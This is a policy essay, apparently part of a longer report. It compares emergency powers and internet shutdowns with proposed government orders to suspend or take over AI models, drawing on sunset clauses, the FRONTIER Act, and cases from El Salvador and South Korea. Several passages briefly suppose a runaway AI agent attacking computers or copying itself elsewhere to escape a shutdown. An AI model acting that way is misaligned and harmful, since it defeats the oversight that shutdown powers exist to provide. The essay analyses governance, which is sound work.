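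When governments give a reason for a shutdown, it is usually national security or public safety. Outside India, authorities publicly acknowledged only about a third of the shutdowns linked to protests. Some stated reasons have little to do with an emergency. The Taliban said their shutdown in Afghanistan was meant to curb "immorality". In Papua New Guinea, the police minister blocked Facebook for two days over misinformation and pornography, using a law meant to combat terrorism and cybercrime.

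Shutdowns vary widely in length. One in Angola in July 2025, before a planned protest, lasted at least three hours. Panama cut off one province for nearly two weeks. Togo slowed the internet from morning until midnight every day for more than two months. Residents of Annobón, an island in Equatorial Guinea, have had no internet since July 2024. At the end of 2025, 75 shutdowns in 33 countries were ongoing.

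Tanzania's national blackout shows how much a government can do in a short time. On 29 October 2025, during a general election, the authorities cut off the whole country's internet for five days and extended the order to satellite services. They also imposed a curfew, and the electricity went out. Security forces shot protesters while most people had no way to send pictures abroad. Some Tanzanians still recorded what they saw, and activists got the videos out in small batches. After the vote, election observers publicly condemned such a shutdown for the first time, according to Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025*.

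Access Now and a coalition of local groups count shutdowns using measurements of network traffic, news reports and personal accounts. This method misses shutdowns that nobody reports, which are most likely in war zones. The total also depends on what counts as one shutdown. The data record six shutdowns for exams in Iraq, but those six involved 36 separate national interruptions and 16 more in the Kurdistan region. A cut in a single Burmese township counts the same as one that disconnects all of Afghanistan.

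The definition also covers more than government orders to operators. It includes Russian missile strikes that knocked out Ukrainian networks, attacks by hackers, and 94 blocks of individual platforms. The United States is on the list because TikTok went offline there for 14 hours in January 2025, under a law that required its Chinese owner to sell it.

Other counts differ widely. Surfshark, a company that sells tools for getting round blocks, counted 81 new restrictions in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Internet censorship hit 'half the world’s population' in 2025, Surfshark warns* (2026). UN Geneva's *UN warns rising internet shutdowns digital blackouts spread* (2026) mentioned at least 300 incidents over two years, roughly what Access Now counted for 2024 alone. The data are good evidence that shutdowns are common and that governments use them for many purposes, but weaker evidence of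 small year-to-year changes. Better monitoring could easily explain the rise from 304 to 313.

### What carries over to AI

The clearest warning from internet shutdowns is that officials can stretch vague legal triggers. Indian law allows a suspension in a "public emergency" or in the interest of "public safety", and officials have used those words to justify shutdowns during exams. Officials could stretch a phrase like "loss of control" in the same way, from an AI agent attacking a power grid to a chatbot that embarrasses a minister. Listing reasons in the statute doesn't help much if officials can copy the same sentence into every order. Requiring checkable facts would help more, such as what the model did, when, and which test or log shows it.

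Secrecy is already a problem for AI, since the public read the June letter to Anthropic only because a news organisation obtained it. The West Bengal case suggests that secrecy also hinders courts, which can't assess an order they haven't seen. I think an AI law should require the government to publish the order, with its reasons and end date, within a day or two, and let it black out only details that would help an attacker. Reviewers' decisions should also be public.

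India's committee also illustrates a weakness of internal review, since an official has strong reasons not to overrule a close colleague during a crisis. Review under the Kill Switch Act would be weaker still, because a company would first ask the same Secretary who had shut it down to reconsider. A legislature would have to set up an outside reviewer before the crisis, because the reviewer would need access to the technical evidence and enough expertise to understand it.

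Shutdowns can also harm bystanders, even if nobody in the government intends it. When the Democratic Republic of Congo shut down the internet in Goma during a rebel attack in January 2025, a UN official said that the shutdown severely hindered humanitarian aid. Hospitals and banks that build their work around one AI model would be in a similar position, through no fault of their own, if it were switched off overnight.

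The people a shutdown targets may cope with it better than anyone else. Thailand cut off electricity and internet to parts of Myanmar near its border to stop online fraud. The fraud centres switched to their own generators and Starlink satellite internet, and sold power to their neighbours at a large markup. An order to an AI company to switch off a model could likewise cut off its honest customers but miss a criminal group with its own copy.

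When people get around an internet shutdown, for example by using satellite internet, governments tend to respond by extending the power. Iran made it a crime in 2025 to buy or use unauthorised satellite equipment, and Syria and the Houthi authorities in Yemen confiscated satellite terminals. Shutdowns of satellite internet rose from four in 2024 to 14 in 2025. If an order to shut down an AI model failed because people had downloaded copies, a government might start searching private computers for them. A legislature should decide in advance whether to allow such searches.

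### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI model can itself be the source of the danger. A government that shuts down the internet is instead guessing that millions of people, most of whom have no violent plans, will do less harm if they can't communicate. Switching off an AI agent that is breaking into a hospital's computers stops the attack directly, unless the agent has copied itself elsewhere. Engineers can also test a model to find out whether it does what officials fear. These differences make it easier for an honest government to justify an AI shutdown and for a court to detect a false justification.

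Internet and AI shutdowns usually differ in purpose, too. Many internet shutdowns are meant to stop people from speaking, organising or showing the world what the police are doing. Rosson and Anthonio linked 70 of the shutdowns in 2025 to killings, torture or other grave abuses. Switching off a model leaves people with their phones and cameras, so it does much less to hide such abuses. Internet shutdowns are often censorship, but that is no reason to assume that every AI shutdown order is.

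But millions of people now use AI models to find information and write, and a government could switch one off because of what it tells voters, then call the order a safety measure. One way to test whether the safety concern is real is to ask whether a narrower order would remove the danger. If officials are worried about hacking, they should be satisfied when the company disables the model's hacking abilities. If they still insist on a full shutdown in the week before an election, a judge should be suspicious.

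A model is also easier to replace than the internet. Someone who loses access to Claude can often switch to a rival the same afternoon, but an Afghan whose whole country is offline has no alternative. Easy switching makes an order against a single model less harmful, but also less useful if rival models are just as dangerous. An order covering every leading model would solve that problem, but it would bring the harm to bystanders much closer to that of a national blackout.

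Finally, outsiders can detect an internet shutdown by measuring traffic, even if the government denies it. Access Now's figures depend on this visibility. Outsiders would also notice if an AI model disappeared, but they might not notice if a company weakened it or withheld it from certain customers at an official's request. A similar record for AI may depend on a legal duty for companies to report every restriction a government requests, even informally.

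## Do sunset clauses end emergency powers?

A sunset clause ends a power only if whoever can renew it chooses not to. In Manipur, for example, Indian officials kept the internet off by signing a new order every five days.

An emergency measure can have as many as three expiry dates. The order itself may expire, like a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, which has a 45-day limit. The declaration of emergency may also expire. In the United States, it lapses after a year unless the president continues it. Finally, the law that grants the power may expire, as most of the Defense Production Act does. These dates are independent, so even a temporary law can allow orders with no end date. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic had none of the three, and the law behind it, the Export Control Reform Act, is permanent.

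The effect of a sunset clause also depends on who can renew the power. Officials who can renew their own powers don't have to persuade anyone, but if renewal requires a vote of the legislature, supporters must win a majority before the power expires.

### Renewal by the president

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act partly to end old emergencies. Becky Little of History.com writes that a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated ones still in force, including Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. The act ended all four and limited future emergencies to one year, unless the president extends them by publishing a notice and sending it to Congress.

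The oldest emergency still in force has lasted longer than Roosevelt's had when the committee found it. President Carter declared it on 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, and used it to freeze Iranian government property. The hostages came home in January 1981, but the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), which runs to 24 June 2026, lists a renewal in November 2025, almost 46 years after the declaration.

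The Brennan Center lists 91 emergencies. When the list closed, 47 of them were less than a year old or had been renewed within the past year, and 24 of those 47 dated from before 2016. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* counts 48 in force. Trump declared the bulk-power emergency after the Brennan Center's list closed.

Because the list covers every declaration under one law, it is better evidence than a few famous cases. In 33 of the 91 entries, a president or Congress formally ended the emergency, sometimes because a new one had replaced it. Only five emergencies seem to have expired on their own, including the one over H1N1 flu in 2009. Another six entries record neither a renewal nor an ending. The annual deadline has rarely ended an emergency by itself, though it may have prompted some of the formal endings by giving the White House a reason to review each emergency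 every year. One of the five expiries changed little, because President Obama declared a new emergency in June 2012 to protect the same Russian uranium assets.

Presidents renew emergency powers because renewal has almost no downside for them, while stopping could have a large one. In September 2026 Trump renewed the emergency that George W. Bush declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He wrote in the notice that "the terrorist threat continues", according to Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*. Bush's companion order on terrorist financing has lasted just as long. Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, wrote that "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic". No president wants to have dropped a terrorism power a month before an attack. An official deciding whether to release a dangerous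 AI model would have the same worry.

Presidents have sometimes kept an emergency in force after ending the measures it was meant to support. In 2014 Obama ended the main provisions of a 2003 emergency over Iraq but left the emergency itself in place, and Trump renewed it in May 2026. In March 2026 Trump renewed his emergency over the trade deficit, a month after ending tariffs he had imposed under it. A president can attach new measures to an old emergency, as the Biden administration proposed to do with its cloud rule.

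A long emergency isn't necessarily an abuse. Many of the 47 emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments and armed groups, and the reasons for those sanctions may well still exist. But after 20 or 30 years, Congress has had plenty of time to put them into ordinary law.

Whether an emergency ends also depends on whether anyone can tell that the danger has passed, which is easy with a hurricane but impossible to certify with terrorism. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, notes that before 2019 presidents made only five declarations that did not use IEEPA, all in response to sudden, unexpected events. The one for Hurricane Katrina lasted eight weeks, while the one for the 2001 attacks has lasted 25 years.

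An AI emergency could have a clear end point or none. Engineers can show that they have stopped a runaway agent and closed the route it used. But the fear that a foreign intelligence service might one day obtain a model, which was Lutnick's stated reason in June, has no clear end point. An expiry date is most valuable in emergencies of this second kind, which are also those in which the official in charge is least likely to give up the power.

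### When an emergency replaces an expired law

The Export Administration Act of 1979 was temporary, and Congress let it lapse several times. Presidents responded by declaring emergencies and using IEEPA to keep the export regulations in force. The Brennan Center lists six of these declarations between 1983 and 2001. Bush made the last one on 17 August 2001, three days before the act expired.

The Export Administration Act lapsed in 2001, and Congress did not replace it until August 2018. For those 17 years, the rules on which sensitive goods American companies could sell abroad depended on a national emergency that the president renewed by notice each summer. The replacement, the Export Control Reform Act, has no expiry date, so a series of temporary measures ended in a permanent power. The emergency also remained in force, because Congress kept three sanctions provisions from the old act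 and told presidents to carry them out through the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Trump renewed the emergency again in August 2025.

Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, recalls Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". In 2001, the expiry of an export control statute led President Bush to declare an emergency. He had a good reason to act, since without the controls companies could have legally exported some dangerous technology. But the declaration also took the pressure off Congress to pass a new law, because the controls stayed in place however often negotiations failed.

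The Defense Production Act lapsed in October 1990, while the United States was moving troops to the Gulf, and the government issued priority orders under other laws, including the Selective Service Act. A sunset clause therefore has little effect if officials can do the same thing under another law. The FRONTIER Act would partly prevent this by making section 8 the only way to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

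Congress last gave the Defense Production Act a long extension in 2018, which ran until September 2025. Since then, Congress has extended the act by less than a year at a time, most recently to December 2026. Frequent deadlines give Congress more chances to change the act, but short extensions often pass inside larger bills, with little debate about the powers. The act also lets the government carry out contracts and commitments made before the expiry date, so a large order for computing capacity could continue after the power used to place it has expired.

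The act's requisition power did lapse on schedule in 1953, as the Korean War was ending, and Congress never restored it.

### Renewal by a legislature

The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the 2001 attacks, set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire on 31 December 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It kept an expiry date on the other two. One allowed wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone, and the second, section 215, let the FBI obtain court orders for business records.

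Congress extended section 215 several more times. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was using section 215 to collect the phone records of most Americans. The provision expired on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress revived it with a ban on bulk collection. The deadline helped reformers because supporters of the provision needed a new law and could not pass one without accepting limits.

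Section 215 lapsed again on 15 March 2020 after the House and Senate failed to agree on the terms of another extension, and Congress did not revive it. The lapse resulted more from deadlock than from a considered decision that the FBI no longer needed the power. The FBI could still use Section 215 for investigations that had begun before that date, and an older, narrower law on business records took effect again. The wiretap provision lapsed on the same day. Of the 16 temporary provisions, 14 became permanent and two expired after more than 18 years.

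A French law of 1955 lets the government declare a state of emergency for only 12 days, and parliament must approve anything longer. After the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015, the National Assembly approved the first three-month extension by 551 votes to 6. Parliament extended the emergency five more times, and it lasted almost two years. The police carried out more than 4,000 searches without a judge's prior approval. Officials also put climate activists under house arrest during the UN summit in Paris, although the attacks had nothing to do with climate protests.

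France's state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two days after President Macron signed a counter-terrorism law that kept parts of it. The law let officials close places of worship, set up security zones, restrict a suspect's movements and search homes. It was milder than the emergency regime in some ways. For example, a judge had to approve each home search beforehand, and a suspect under restrictions could move around at least his own town. These four powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them to July 2021 and then made them permanent.

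The French public therefore regained some limits on the powers, but the powers no longer had an end date. That is better than an endless emergency, but it shows that requiring another body's vote doesn't guarantee much resistance. In the first weeks after an attack, the vote may be close to unanimous. Later votes are more likely to produce amendments than a refusal.

The sunset clause in Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 worked more as intended. Most of the act's temporary powers expired in March 2022, after two years, and ministers had given some up earlier. By then most people could see that the worst of the pandemic was over. But the legal power for the lockdowns came mainly from a 1984 public health act and has no expiry date.

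### Two years under the FRONTIER Act

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives limits the length of each order but not the number of renewals. If the Secretary of Commerce suspended a model and let every order run for its full length, the orders would end on these days:

| Stage | Last day |
|---|---|
| Provisional order | 45 |
| Final order | 135 |
| First renewal | 225 |
| Second renewal | 315 |
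| Third renewal | 405 |
| Fourth renewal | 495 |
| Fifth renewal | 585 |
| Sixth renewal | 675 |
| Seventh renewal | 765 |

A two-year (730-day) suspension would need seven renewals, because the sixth would expire 55 days too early. The Secretary alone would have to make one preliminary judgement and then eight full findings, and Congress would only receive copies. The bill requires the Secretary to consult the department's Under Secretary for AI Security, but the Secretary appoints that official and can ignore the advice.

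This is still much stricter than the National Emergencies Act. Each renewal needs a new finding, so a notice that the threat continues would not be enough. The company can also apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. After a refusal, however, the Secretary can quickly dismiss a new application that relies mainly on the same facts.

The bill also restricts letting an order expire and then issuing an identical one. A final order is possible only while a provisional order is in force, and a second provisional order requires materially different facts. If the Secretary missed a renewal deadline, the suspension would end and could not restart on the old evidence. British ministers, by contrast, can make the same emergency regulations again every 30 days. However, a Secretary could easily find different facts, because researchers regularly discover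 new jailbreaks and each one might justify a new provisional order.

Suspending a model for two years is close to banning it permanently, because newer models will probably have replaced it by then. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. A company could therefore lose a whole product line to a series of temporary orders.

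Section 8 itself would never expire. Congress would not have to reconsider the power after five years, when it might know much more about which AI risks were real.

### What a renewal should require

The simplest improvement would be to let the Secretary act alone at first and require someone else's approval after a few months. A company's engineers may need several weeks to fix a model, and officials may need that long to test the repair. After two or three renewals, the question is less technical and more about whether the country should continue without the model, and the person who switched it off is not the best judge of that.

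"New evidence" also needs a careful definition. A model's weights don't change while it is switched off, so a Secretary could honestly report the same danger every 90 days. A useful renewal finding would also cover what has changed around the model, such as whether the company has built better safeguards or whether anyone can now download a rival with the same abilities. If either has happened, the suspension may be hurting honest customers without protecting anyone.

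Strict deadlines are risky because legislatures miss them over unrelated disputes, and a shutdown order that lapsed by accident could let a dangerous model back online immediately. If a takeover lapsed, the machines would instead return to the company that was running them before. A law could therefore give shutdown orders some leeway, such as a single one-week extension if a vote is already scheduled, but allow no extension for takeovers. If the owner is the source of the danger, the government could still use a shutdown order against it.

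### What the government must give back

When a shutdown order expires, the company can turn its model back on, but expiry alone may not undo a takeover. When emergency regulations under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act lapse, anything officials have already done under them still stands. If ministers confiscated a data centre, the owner would not automatically get it back when the regulations lapsed on the thirtieth day. The only duty the FRONTIER Act imposes at expiry is to notify Congress within seven days. That is reasonable because the bill doesn't allow seizures, but a bill that did would need far stronger requirements.

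Returning seized compute is the easiest duty to enforce, because inspectors can count chips and visit buildings. The government should inventory the machines when it seizes them and set a return date for each. It should also plan from the first week how to move its own work elsewhere. Otherwise, hospitals or army units may depend on the seized machines by the last day, and officials will say they cannot safely let the order end.

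Copied model weights are hard to take back when emergency powers expire, because nobody can prove that a file no longer exists anywhere. The best protection is to avoid making copies. Officials could instead use the model on the company's own servers, under supervision. If they must hold a copy, they could keep it encrypted and leave the key with somebody outside the government. Destroying the key would then make every encrypted copy useless, but not any unencrypted copy an official had secretly saved.

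The duty to delete should also cover models that the government made from the original. Otherwise, an agency could delete the weights it took but keep a version it had trained further, or a new model trained on the original's answers. The FRONTIER Act already describes both cases to stop companies from evading a suspension. A takeover law could use the same wording to bind the government.

Courts may need some of this material as evidence. If the company sues over the takeover, a judge will want the logs of who used the model and for what, and perhaps a copy of the modified model. The law could require officials to hand one sealed copy to the court and delete the rest.

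Special access can also outlast an order, as it did with Mythos 5, and so can promises like Anthropic's. An emergency law could cancel officials' accounts and passwords, and any list of approved users, on the day an order expires. Promises a company made under the order could lapse 60 days later unless it chose to renew them. The company would not be entirely free to refuse if the government could immediately issue another order, which is a further reason to ban identical orders.

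An inspector from outside the ministry that used the power should check all this. The inspector could have 30 days to visit the sites, read the access logs and publish a list of anything the government had kept. Officials who hid a copy should face criminal penalties, as company staff who wilfully broke a suspension would under the FRONTIER Act.

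## Can legislatures end an emergency, and do supermajority votes help?

A legislature's control over an emergency depends heavily on what happens if it does nothing. In some countries the emergency ends unless legislators vote to continue it, and in others it continues until they vote to stop it. Legislators in a crisis are often frightened or divided and may struggle to meet, so this default can matter more than the number of votes required.

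*The Emergency Constitution*, by the Yale law professor Ackerman (2004), compares how several democracies start and end emergencies. Germany needs a two-thirds vote of its lower house to enter a "state of defence", but the state lasts until both houses vote to end it. Portugal limits an emergency to 15 days unless its parliament renews it. Poland gives the president 90 days and lets the lower house grant one extension of 60 days, after which the emergency must end. Ackerman thought the Polish limit too rigid, because a government that still faced the danger might break the law.

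Making emergencies expire by default doesn't guarantee that they end either. Israel has been in an official state of emergency since its founding, although its legislators have to renew it at least once a year, which takes only a simple majority.

### How Congress lost the power to end an emergency by majority vote

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and does not go to the president. Lawmakers chose concurrent resolutions to avoid a veto, according to Good Authority's *Why Congress's rebuke of Trump's emergency declaration matters despite the president's veto*. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled out this method in *INS v. Chadha*, a case about a law that let one chamber overrule a government decision not to deport someone. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights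 only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Two years later Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member votes, a president can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators or 146 representatives.

A president can veto a resolution to end an emergency, as President Trump did in 2019. On 15 February he declared an emergency over the Mexican border, which he used to find money for a wall. *Trust the Process*, by Manne and Weinberger, recounts that the House voted 245–182 to end it and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41. Only 13 House Republicans had joined the Democrats, according to Just Security's *Time to Rehabilitate the Legislative Veto*. Trump vetoed the resolution the day after the Senate vote.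 On 26 March the House voted 248–181 to override him (Causes, *Congress Moves to End Trump's Border Emergency Declaration, Prompting Another Veto Fight*), 38 votes short of two-thirds. Congress tried again that autumn and failed. The emergency lasted until President Biden ended it in January 2021, almost two years after majorities in both chambers had voted against it.

The act at least makes it hard for congressional leaders to keep a resolution from a vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*, a committee has 15 days to report on it, after which members can bring it to the floor, and the chamber must then vote within three days unless it decides otherwise. Under the act, each chamber also "shall meet" every six months to consider ending an emergency. Ackerman found in 2004 that neither had ever done so, and the courts have not forced them to. Even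 if Congress overrode a veto, the president could declare a new emergency the next day.

### Bills that would reverse the default

The simplest reform would make emergencies expire unless Congress approves them. An emergency would then end if 51 senators refused to approve it, and the president would have nothing to veto. The House rejected a similar rule in 1975, before *Chadha*, while Congress was writing the National Emergencies Act. That amendment would have ended emergencies after 30 days unless Congress extended them.

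Representatives Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat, and Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, proposed the same 30-day period in August 2026. Their bill would require Congress to approve both the declaration and the powers used under it within that time (Office of Rep. Steve Cohen, *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act*, 2026). Protect Democracy's *The ARTICLE ONE Act* adds that if Congress refused, the president could not declare another emergency on the same facts for the rest of the term. That would stop the president from declaring the same emergency again the next day, though a president might still argue that the facts had changed.

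The idea has had bipartisan support for years but has not become law. Aftergood (2019), in *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"*, described a Senate bill with the same name and the same 30-day rule. It had cleared a committee 12 to 2, according to POGO's *Bipartisan Coalition Urges Senate Leadership to Allow a Vote*. A House committee approved another version in September 2024. The National Emergencies Reform Act, which would also end every emergency after five years, went to House committees in June 2025, and Congress Docket's *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action since. A president has little reason to sign any of these bills, and members of the president's party have little reason to override a veto.

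The bills would also not cover much of what the government did to AI and its power supply in 2026. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, notes that the 2024 version exempted emergencies that rely only on IEEPA, the law on foreign transactions. The bulk-power emergency of August 2026 relies on that law, so it would probably have continued without a vote. The June letter to Anthropic needed no declaration, so Congress would have had nothing to approve. A reform aimed at AI would have to require a vote on the order itself.

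### Ackerman's escalator

Ackerman argued that a majority vote was not enough, because a governing party could renew an emergency indefinitely and campaign as the country's protector. Writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he proposed what he called a "supermajoritarian escalator". The president could act alone for a week if Congress was sitting, or two weeks if it was not. After that, each extension would need more votes than the last. If the rule applied to both chambers and everybody voted, it would require:

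| Period | Share needed | House (435 members) | Senate (100 members) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week or two | None | None | None |
| Next two or three months | Majority | 218 | 51 |
| Next two months | 60 percent | 261 | 60 |
| Next two months | 70 percent | 305 | 70 |
| Every two months after that | 80 percent | 348 | 80 |

After six or seven months, 21 senators could end the emergency by voting no. Ackerman expected that a president who knew he would soon need the opposition's votes would use his powers more cautiously from the first day and avoid targeting groups that the opposition represents.

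The escalator would also help legislators who are nervous about opposing the president. In the week after an attack, a member who cares about civil liberties can vote for the emergency without changing the result. A few months later, the same member can justify opposing another extension by saying that he has already supported the president twice.

Ackerman would lower the voting threshold only gradually after an emergency ended, so that a government could not let the emergency lapse and then start a new one with a bare majority. If the last extension had needed 80 percent, a new emergency two months later would still need 70 percent.

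To judge whether enough members would vote against an extension, Ackerman looked at how the 2001–2002 Congress had voted on 15 issues chosen by the American Civil Liberties Union. He found that 115 representatives had taken the union's side at least 80 percent of the time, and only 88 votes would be needed to block an extension at the top step. However, the same Congress had passed the PATRIOT Act by huge margins. This voting record is better evidence of how members might vote six months after an attack than in the first weeks, but his plan relies on those later votes.

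### Objections to the escalator

The constitutional scholars Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge objected to the whole approach in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004). They began by complaining that the season for "talk of leaving the Constitution behind" had arrived. They thought Ackerman's essay was brave, and the most ambitious of several "elaborate superstructures" that attempted the impossible by permitting drastic measures in a crisis while leaving the constitution unharmed. If the ordinary constitution still applies in a crisis, a special set of rules may only make it easier to leave the constitution behind.

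Ackerman (2004), in *This Is Not a War*, acknowledged the "problems and imponderables" that these critics and David Cole, another law professor, had raised. He replied that governors and presidents already declare emergencies routinely, so his plan would build on a familiar practice. He expected that without the plan, presidents would answer the next attack with more talk of war, and he preferred that they have to ask Congress for limited powers. The June letter to Anthropic supports his side, since the government used an ordinary power that gave Congress no vote.

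A determined minority could also end emergency powers that the country still needed. Ackerman thought an overwhelming majority would hold together while the danger was obvious, but 21 senators might demand an unrelated tax cut in return for their votes. Ackerman himself admitted that a president who needs more opposition votes has more reason to hide embarrassing facts from the people casting them. He would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the committees overseeing the emergency. The opposition would name three candidates to chair each committee, and the governing party would pick one. The committees would see every government document immediately and report to their colleagues before each vote, in secret if necessary.

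Another objection is legal: one Congress generally cannot make it harder for the next one to pass laws. Ackerman himself campaigned in the 1990s against a House rule requiring 60 percent for tax increases. He argued that emergency detention was different because the Constitution lets Congress suspend habeas corpus only in cases of "Rebellion or Invasion", so a high threshold would help keep that power exceptional. This argument doesn't transfer easily to AI, because Congress regulates companies and their products under powers it uses every day, like the power to tax. Ackerman also conceded that a later Congress could repeal the escalator by ordinary law. A president with a bare majority in both chambers could therefore remove the rule just when it began to constrain him, unless senators blocked the repeal by refusing to end debate.

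### South Africa's two-step version

South Africa has a simpler rule for raising the required vote, adopted after the long emergencies of the apartheid era. Under section 37 of the constitution, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, by up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of the Assembly's members, and each later one needs 60 percent.

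Because this rule is in the constitution, a temporary majority can't easily repeal it. But Ackerman noted that the African National Congress then held 266 of the 400 seats. Renewing an emergency takes 60 percent, or 240 votes, so the party could have done it indefinitely without any opposition votes. After voters reduced it to 159 seats in the 2024 election, it would have needed 81 votes from outside the party.

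The government has also handled an emergency without invoking section 37. During the Covid-19 pandemic it declared a "state of disaster" under a 2002 law, and a minister extended it month by month for two years, so the 60 percent rule never applied. A country that wrote an escalator for AI emergencies would need to block similar workarounds, as section 8 of the FRONTIER Act tries to do.

### El Salvador: 57 renewals with a supermajority

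El Salvador's rules look strict. Suspended rights return automatically after 30 days unless legislators pass a new decree. Infobae's *Asamblea Legislativa aprueba nueva prórroga del Régimen de Excepción en El Salvador* (2026) quotes the constitution as allowing a new decree only if the circumstances that caused the emergency continue. Suspending the right to a defence and the normal limit on police detention also requires the votes of three-quarters of all deputies. That threshold is higher than South Africa's and close to the top of Ackerman's scale.

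In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele's government obtained the first emergency decree on 27 March 2022, after gangs killed dozens of people in a day. On 24 November 2026 the Legislative Assembly renewed the emergency for the 57th time. Diario Digital Cronio's *Asamblea extiende el régimen de excepción en El Salvador* (2026) reports 57 votes in favour, one against and two absences.

The threshold doesn't bind because Bukele's party, Nuevas Ideas, holds 54 of the 60 seats, or 90 percent. Three-quarters is 45 votes and Ackerman's highest step, 80 percent, is 48, so the party could renew an emergency alone even if six of its deputies voted no. Ackerman assumed that modern societies were too divided to sustain such majorities for long.

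Frequent votes haven't produced much debate either. For the November renewal, the Assembly skipped its normal procedure at the request of the ruling party's legislative leader and took up the decree the same day. The government's reasons have also changed. In 2022 it cited a wave of murders. The murder rate has since fallen to 1.3 per 100,000 people by the government's own figures, and Infobae's *El Salvador prorrogó el régimen de excepción ante alertas por reclutamiento* (2026) describes a request based on encrypted messages, extortion and attempts to recruit children. Those are real crimes, but every country has some of them, so an emergency that continues until they stop will probably never end.

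The first decree, in 2022, also suspended freedom of association, but later renewals restored it, according to Infobae's *Asamblea de El Salvador prorrogó por 55ª vez el régimen de excepción* (2026). Infobae's *El Salvador extiende el régimen de excepción por 30 días más* (2026) cites a university poll in which 68.9 percent wanted the emergency to continue, so Bukele's supporters can fairly say that the Assembly is doing what voters want. The people harmed are a minority, and no voting threshold protects them. According to the latest decree, there have been 93,694 arrests and more than 12,500 convictions, or about 13 convictions for every 100 arrests after more than four years. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights has called for an end to the emergency, citing reports of arbitrary detention.

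A popular leader could do the same with AI. If a government had credibly stopped one terrible attack by taking over a company's models, a loyal legislature might renew the takeover every month for years.

### South Korea: a legislature that stopped martial law overnight

Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared on television South Korea's first martial law in 44 years. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of anti-state activities. By default, martial law in South Korea continues until legislators vote to end it, but they need only a majority of all members (151 of 300), and the president must comply.

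*Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection* (Koo, 2026) reports that Yoon tried to stop the Assembly from meeting by sending troops and police to seal it off and ordering the arrest of its speaker and the main party leaders. Soldiers arrived by helicopter and tried to storm the chamber, but enough members got past the blockade to hold a vote. According to News Ghana's *South Korea Jails Former President for Life Over Martial Law* (2026), 190 members voted unanimously within three hours to end martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

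The resolution passed 190–0, but if the troops had kept out another 40 members, the rest could not have passed it, even unanimously. The Constitutional Court later credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Automated forces might carry out such orders in full.

The constitution required Yoon to consult his cabinet before issuing the decree, but this check inside the government had already failed. Several of the 11 members he summoned testified that he told them what he had decided, and he did not properly notify nine others. According to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026), the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, finding that the decree had no legal basis and broke the required procedure. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year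 sentence for violating cabinet members' rights, falsifying the proclamation and using his guards to resist arrest.

The most serious case is still under appeal. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for insurrection because he had used troops to paralyse the Assembly. He argues that declaring martial law was not itself insurrection and that he meant to warn the opposition. Prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, and the appeals court is due to rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). Yoon is also appealing a 30-year sentence over drone flights into North Korea. Prosecutors say he ordered the flights to create a pretext for martial law, while his lawyers say they were a response to the rubbish-filled balloons sent by the North.

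If South Korea had required two-thirds of the Assembly to end martial law, the 190 votes to end it would have fallen ten short. Requiring a supermajority to continue an emergency protects the public, but requiring one to end an emergency, as the United States now does, protects the president.

### What legislators would need in an AI emergency

Ackerman's committees would have every government document, but that might not be enough to judge a claim about an AI model. In the dispute over the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak, for example, a legislator reading both sides' accounts could not have told who was right. Members would need engineers with security clearances who worked for the legislature and had permission to repeat the government's tests on the suspended model and its rivals. The developer should also be able to answer the classified evidence in a closed hearing, so that the committee doesn't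 hear only from the officials who want the extension.

Legislators could appoint some of these people in advance. Ackerman points to Ethiopia, whose constitution requires an inquiry board during every emergency. The board must publish the names of detainees within a month and advise the legislature on any request to extend the emergency. A similar board for AI could list the suspended models and the organisations that still had access to them. Ethiopia has a poor record on democracy, so the example shows only that such a board can exist. Its members would need protection from dismissal.

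Legislators could find it harder to meet than Korean members did in Seoul, who still had working phones and could watch events live on their way to the Assembly. An AI-assisted attack might take down phone and internet networks, or a government might switch them off and blame the attack. Remote voting would be a poor substitute, because an attacker able to disrupt the electricity grid might also forge votes or imitate a party leader's voice. It would be safer to name two or three meeting places in advance, tell members to go to the first within 24 hours of losing contact, and count votes on paper.

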